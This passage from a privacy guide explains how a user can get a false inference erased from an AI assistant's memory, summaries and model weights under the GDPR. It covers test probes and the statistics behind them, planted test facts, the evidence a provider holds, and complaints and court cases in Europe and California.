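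The CNIL prefers general rules, such as replacing the names of private people in outputs, to a list of people who have asked for deletion. A list can block answers about everyone who shares a name and reveal whose names are on it. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped in the middle of any answer that contained the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Users soon found several other blocked names, including those of people who had complained about ChatGPT's statements.

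Thaker and colleagues found in 2024 that simple prompts and filters could match fine-tuning methods on unlearning benchmarks. Prompts and filters leave the data in the weights, so a good score on these benchmarks doesn't show that data have been erased. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter, and users have often found ways around filters on hosted models.

A filter on Nora's name would deal with her most realistic worry about the weights, that a stranger might ask about her and get an answer drawn from her chats. It would not change the advice she receives herself, because the assistant can suggest the cautious option without writing her name.

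### Copies in other models

Removing data from one model does not remove them from models already built from it. CNIL's *Open source AI project* explains that if a developer publishes a model trained on personal data, models built from it are likely to contain those data too, as are models built from those. Grasshoff and colleagues call these descendants "models in the dark" because each company typically knows only its immediate supplier and customers.

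The provider's duties depend on how it distributed the model. If it runs the model only on its own servers, it only has to update its own copy. If it gave copies to particular companies, it has a duty under Article 19 to inform them of a correction or erasure, and the CNIL expects it to send them the new version. If it published the weights for anyone to download, it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of an erasure request, but it has no matching duty for corrections. Downloads are also hard to trace. Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times.

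ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on servers that their providers control or rent, so an update can reach every user. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have also published the weights of some models. If any of those models were trained on users' chats, directly or through a teacher model, a later deletion couldn't reach the copies already on other people's computers.

In August 2026 the CNIL updated Genmod, a tool that shows the family tree of models with published weights. It could help a regulator find models derived from one that a provider had to correct. Outsiders have no comparable way to trace models that a company distils and keeps on its own servers, so Nora has to rely on the provider's answer about those.

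## Checking the result and challenging a refusal

Suppose the provider tells Nora that it has deleted "Is planning to resign" and everything derived from it. She can check part of that herself by asking the assistant questions and counting how often her supposed resignation comes up. To check the rest, she needs the provider's records. If the provider refuses her request or ignores it, she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

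### Testing before and after the deletion

Nora has to start the test before she deletes anything. If the assistant rarely mentioned her resignation before the deletion, she learns little when it doesn't mention it afterwards.

She first writes a set of probes, which are short questions to ask in new chats. With direct probes, she asks about the subject, for example "What do you know about my plans at work?" With indirect probes, she gives the assistant a chance to use the claim, for example "Should I sign up for the year-long training course?" No probe should mention resigning.

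She also decides in advance what counts as a recurrence, for example any answer that states or assumes she will leave her job. A friend who doesn't know which answers came after the deletion should mark them. She can run the same probes with memory off for comparison, because an assistant might say "if you're thinking of moving on" to anyone who asks about a course.

A temporary chat that can read the assistant's memory of the user lets her test it without adding to her profile, but it may not search old conversations as an ordinary chat does. She should therefore run some tests in ordinary chats and delete those chats afterwards.

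| When | What Nora does |
|---|---|
| Before the request | Runs 60 probes with memory on and 60 with it off; keeps dated screenshots |
| Day of the request | Sends it, and deletes what she can reach herself |
| Within one month | Receives the provider's answer, or notice that it needs more time |
| 30 days after the provider confirms deletion | Waits until then, because OpenAI, for example, normally removes deleted chats within 30 days |
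| The next four weeks | Runs five probes on each of 12 days |
| After the last probe | Sends a second access request |

The second access request should name the deleted entry, ask the provider to confirm that it no longer holds that entry, and ask for a copy of the current profile. The GDPR lets people repeat a request at reasonable intervals, but a controller may refuse excessive requests or charge for them. Nora should therefore explain that she is checking that the entry was deleted.

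### What 60 clean answers mean

Suppose the claim doesn't come up in any of the 60 probes. If the assistant repeats it with probability p each time, the chance of 60 clean answers in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Any rate above about 5% would probably have produced at least one recurrence. Dividing three by the number of probes gives nearly the same limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 probes.

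A rate below the 5% limit could still be a real problem. If the true rate were 1%, Nora would get 60 answers without the claim about 55% of the time. Over 200 relevant chats in the following year, the claim would have an 87% chance of appearing at least once.

A clean result is stronger evidence that the deletion worked if the baseline rate was high. Suppose the assistant repeated the claim in one probe out of five before the deletion. If the deletion changed nothing, the chance of 60 clean answers would be 0.8⁶⁰, or less than two in a million. If the assistant had repeated the claim in only one probe out of 60, she would get 60 clean answers about 36% of the time even if the deletion changed nothing.

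The formula assumes that the probes are independent, but 60 questions asked in one afternoon are not, because they all draw on the same stored profile. Spreading them over 12 days gives a background synthesis time to run in between. If all five answers on a given day always agreed, Nora would have only 12 independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 22%. The true limit for her plan lies between 5% and 22%.

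She should also count direct and indirect probes separately. With 30 of each, the limit is about 10% for either type.

### What probing cannot detect

A provider can hold data that its assistant never uses. During the *New York Times* case, OpenAI kept deleted and temporary chats in a separate, secure system that only a small number of staff could open, according to VentureBeat. Someone who tested ChatGPT about a deleted chat that summer could have got 60 answers showing no trace of it while OpenAI still had the full text. Embeddings that a search index has marked as deleted but left on disk can also go undetected this way.

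An assistant can also use a claim without mentioning it. If "Is planning to resign" remains in a summary, its only effect may be less encouraging advice on the training course. To detect that, Nora has to compare pairs of answers, one with the entry and one without, as in the sign test for "fears failure".

Outside testing is even weaker for model weights. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that it can lead people to conclude wrongly that a model doesn't store their data. People can also conclude wrongly that it does, because, as CNIL points out, an answer about a person may come from a web search or a connected knowledge base, or the model may have made it up. CNIL recommends that developers of generative models query them with selected prompts when someone makes a request, and report what they find. Nora can help by sending the exact prompts that produced the claim.

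### Planting test facts

An invented fact is easier to trace than a real one. Nora could tell the assistant that her allotment has the reference number 482915. The assistant would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a six-digit number in any one answer, so if the number appears in a new chat after she has deleted it, the system almost certainly still had it somewhere.

A user can find out where deleted data remains by putting a different number in each place: one that she asks the assistant to remember, one in an ordinary chat, one in an uploaded file and, if the assistant can read her mailbox, one in an email. After confirming that the assistant can find them all, she deletes each as she would delete real data. If the assistant then finds only the number from the file, she can tell the provider which store to check.

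Nora can use a number to test whether the system copied something, but not whether it will draw a conclusion again. For that, she needs it to make a harmless false inference. Although she is right-handed, she could ask about left-handed scissors in one chat and left-handed guitars in another, then wait for an entry such as "is left-handed" to appear. She then deletes the entry and keeps the chats. If the entry returns, she knows that the system rereads old chats. If it doesn't, she has learned less, because she has tested only one invented trait.

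Planted facts can't show a user whether a provider has removed her chats from a model's weights. Developers do test models by inserting random "canaries" into the training data and checking whether the model reveals them. But Grasshoff and colleagues note that many such methods don't reliably identify memorised data, that the results depend on how the canary and the prompt are designed, and that the tester needs control over the training data. Nora's number, like her email, probably couldn't be recovered even if OpenAI had trained on it.

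### Evidence that only the provider has

The provider has to be able to demonstrate that it complied, and "We have deleted your data" demonstrates very little. A provider that designed its systems with deletion in mind should be able to produce most of the following:

| Where the claim was | Evidence | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | A deletion record with the entry's identifier, the time and the result | The button only hid the entry |
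| Summary | The current text, and a list of the chats the system read to write it | The synthesis reworded the claim or read a deleted chat |
| Search index | A search by account and passage that finds nothing, and the date of the last rebuild | Embeddings remain on disk |
| Backups | The date the last copy expires, and the list of deletions to reapply after a restore | A restored backup could bring the profile back |
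| Other recipients | Their names and the dates of the notices | Copies remain elsewhere |
| Training data | The datasets and the search terms | The search was too narrow |

These records need only an identifier and a date, because a log that quoted the deleted sentence ("Is planning to resign") would be another copy of it.

Nora can ask for some of this information. In *Pankki S* (2023), the CJEU held that a bank customer was entitled to know when and for what purpose staff had consulted his data, though not normally which employees had done so. By analogy, she has a reasonable claim to the dates on which a synthesis read her chats. She has a weaker claim to information about the technical state of the search index, because it is more about the provider's system than about her.

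According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI told a complainant that its training data are unstructured and that it has no index for finding material about a particular person. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, and it found no instance of the complainant's. It also promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from the account. These promises help, but a search for Nora's email address would miss a chat that quotes her complaint about her manager without giving the address.

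OpenAI could not give the same answer about memory, which, as Loomba and Leong observe, typically sits in storage that the company can query.

Regulators can check more than users can because they can demand information, carry out audits and obtain access to the personal data a company holds. Before ChatGPT's agent feature launched in the EU in July 2025, the Irish authority reviewed OpenAI's data-protection impact assessment and asked for a technical demonstration, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. For memory, an auditor could go further and open test accounts, plant facts, request their deletion and then read the stores directly. The auditor could also use Nora's calculation for her probes. If 60 randomly chosen deletions all left nothing behind, the failure rate is probably below 5%, and random selection makes the independence assumption much safer.

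Many organisations would struggle with such an audit. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports on a joint review by European regulators, in which almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance "average". Seventeen reported controllers whose internal procedure for erasure requests was missing, incomplete or outdated. Some controllers equated closing an account with erasing its data. The EDPB recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and lists software that automatically records proof of deletion among the best practices.

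The review includes little directly about AI assistants. More than half of the responding organisations were public bodies, and most respondents hadn't received a single erasure request in the previous two years. Large technology companies probably have better procedures than a local council, but they have far more places to search.

### After a refusal or silence

If Nora's request arrives on 1 March, the provider must answer by 1 April. It can extend the deadline to 1 June, but only if it tells her and explains why by 1 April. If she has heard nothing by then, she can complain at once, although a short reminder to the company's data-protection officer may be quicker.

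The EDPB found that some refusals leave out the required notice that the person can complain or go to court. If the provider refuses only part of the request, she should ask which exception covers each item it has kept.

A complaint to a data-protection authority is free. People in the EU can file where they live, where they work or where the breach happened, and a non-profit organisation can represent them. Where a company's processing affects people in several countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment normally takes the lead. For OpenAI that has been Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) since 15 February 2024. Nora lives in Dublin, so her complaint goes directly to the DPC.

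The complaint should be short and contain the request, the reply, the screenshots, the test results and the outcome she wants, such as an order to erase one named entry. The Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The commissioner told the Irish Examiner that many complainants had used AI, which added to the volume and complexity of the paperwork. Some had pasted their prompts or the chatbot's follow-up replies into the form.

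The resolved OpenAI complaint gives an idea of the pace:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 June 2023 | The person sends OpenAI an access request |
| 4 October 2023 | Dissatisfied with the response, they complain to the Dutch authority |
| 2 April 2024 | The Dutch authority transfers the complaint to Ireland |
| 25 September 2024 | The DPC writes to OpenAI |
| 16 October 2024 | OpenAI sends a copy of the person's data |
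| 9 May 2025 | The DPC signs the record closing the case |

The person waited almost a year for the DPC to write to OpenAI, and received the copy three weeks later. The person told OpenAI on 17 October that they were still dissatisfied, but did not respond when the DPC later set a deadline for objections. The DPC then treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

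Nora should therefore answer every letter from the regulator, even if only to say that she still wants a decision. She can also decline a settlement. In April 2026 the DPC asked a Norwegian who had complained about Meta in 2024 to consider an amicable resolution, and the person refused, according to the campaign group Eko (2026). Accepting makes sense if the provider has really deleted the entry, but less so if she wants a ruling on whether providers may keep inferences like "fears failure".

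If an authority doesn't handle a complaint, or gives no update on it within three months, the person can take the authority to court. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will generally limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, with an extension of up to 12 months for complex cases.

### Going to court and claiming compensation

Nora doesn't have to wait for the regulator before suing the provider. She can sue where the company is established or where she lives, and ask the court to order the correction or deletion. The disadvantages are the cost and the difficulty of proving her case. Suing makes most sense when the entry has caused real harm, or when an organisation is willing to support a test case.

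Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss and for non-material damage, such as distress. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, which had inferred people's likely political leanings, the CJEU held that a breach of the GDPR alone isn't enough to get compensation. The person must show that the breach caused damage, but there is no minimum level of seriousness. Awards can be small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for the mere loss of control over data in a leak from Facebook.

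If the entry "Is planning to resign" reached Nora's HR department and she lost a promotion because of it, she could claim the lost salary. She would need to show that the message went out and that the manager relied on it, so the case could depend on a log from the provider. If the entry only led to gloomy advice about a course, damage would be much harder to prove.

### What complaints about ChatGPT have achieved

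The best-known European complaints concern false statements ChatGPT made about people, which is a different problem from memory. On 29 April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure. Its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for him, and according to the complaint OpenAI said it could not prevent this. OpenAI also didn't disclose where the date came from.

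Austria's regulator decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at the DPC. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending 19 months after it was filed.

The second complaint was more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence (Fortune, 2025). On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him in Norway under the accuracy principle and asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model. Ireland took over that case too. The last entry on noyb's page is a June 2025 update from the DPC, and the case was still pending in early 2026.

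A complaint about an assistant's memory should be easier to decide than Schrems's or Holmen's. They wanted OpenAI to change what a model might generate in future, while Nora wants it to delete a sentence from her account. However, neither of their complaints has yet produced a decision she could cite on how the accuracy principle applies to an AI system.

Italy went furthest. Its data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024. ABC News reported when the fine was announced that December that the Garante had found, among other things, that OpenAI trained on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante also ordered a six-month public information campaign.

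On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The DPC had become OpenAI's lead authority while the Italian case was still open. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, such a case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has reached a final decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before the change, but the court rejected that argument.

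The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land (2026), the questions about training, transparency and age checks now fall to Ireland, at least in principle. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final enforcement action of its kind. But the Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly for lacking a legal basis.

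The 2026 US lawsuits that have drawn attention concern uses of chats other than memory. *Couture v. OpenAI*, filed in California on 13 May, alleges that tracking code in ChatGPT sent users' queries to Meta and Google, according to PPC Land (2026). In September two users filed a proposed class action over human review of chats by outside companies, Law360 reported. Both could still matter for memory because the defendants may argue that users consented. In August OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had consented through its terms of use and privacy policy, according to MediaPost. If courts accept that argument, companies may also use it against users who object to an inference about them.

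### Outside Europe

People outside the EU often have similar rights but different ways to enforce them. In the UK, people can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, and since June 2026 organisations have had to acknowledge data-protection complaints within 30 days. Canada's Office of the Privacy Commissioner found in 2026 that OpenAI's initial collection of personal information for training was too broad. In the United States, 19 states protect a right to delete, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

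In California, a business has 10 business days to confirm receipt of a request to know, correct or delete, and 45 days to answer it, which it can extend to 90. It doesn't have to answer more than two requests to know from the same person in 12 months, so a Californian who uses one to obtain the profile should save the other to check the result. For a false inference, asking for both correction and deletion is safer, because the right to correct is wider than the right to delete.

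If the business refuses or doesn't answer, the consumer can complain to the CPPA, the state's privacy agency, or to the Attorney General. The privacy law generally lets consumers sue only over certain data breaches, not over a refused request. In September 2025 the agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million over its privacy notices and its handling of opt-outs, after a complaint from one consumer in Placerville led to an investigation. The fine goes to the state, so a Californian in Nora's position could get the entry corrected by complaining but would not receive compensation.
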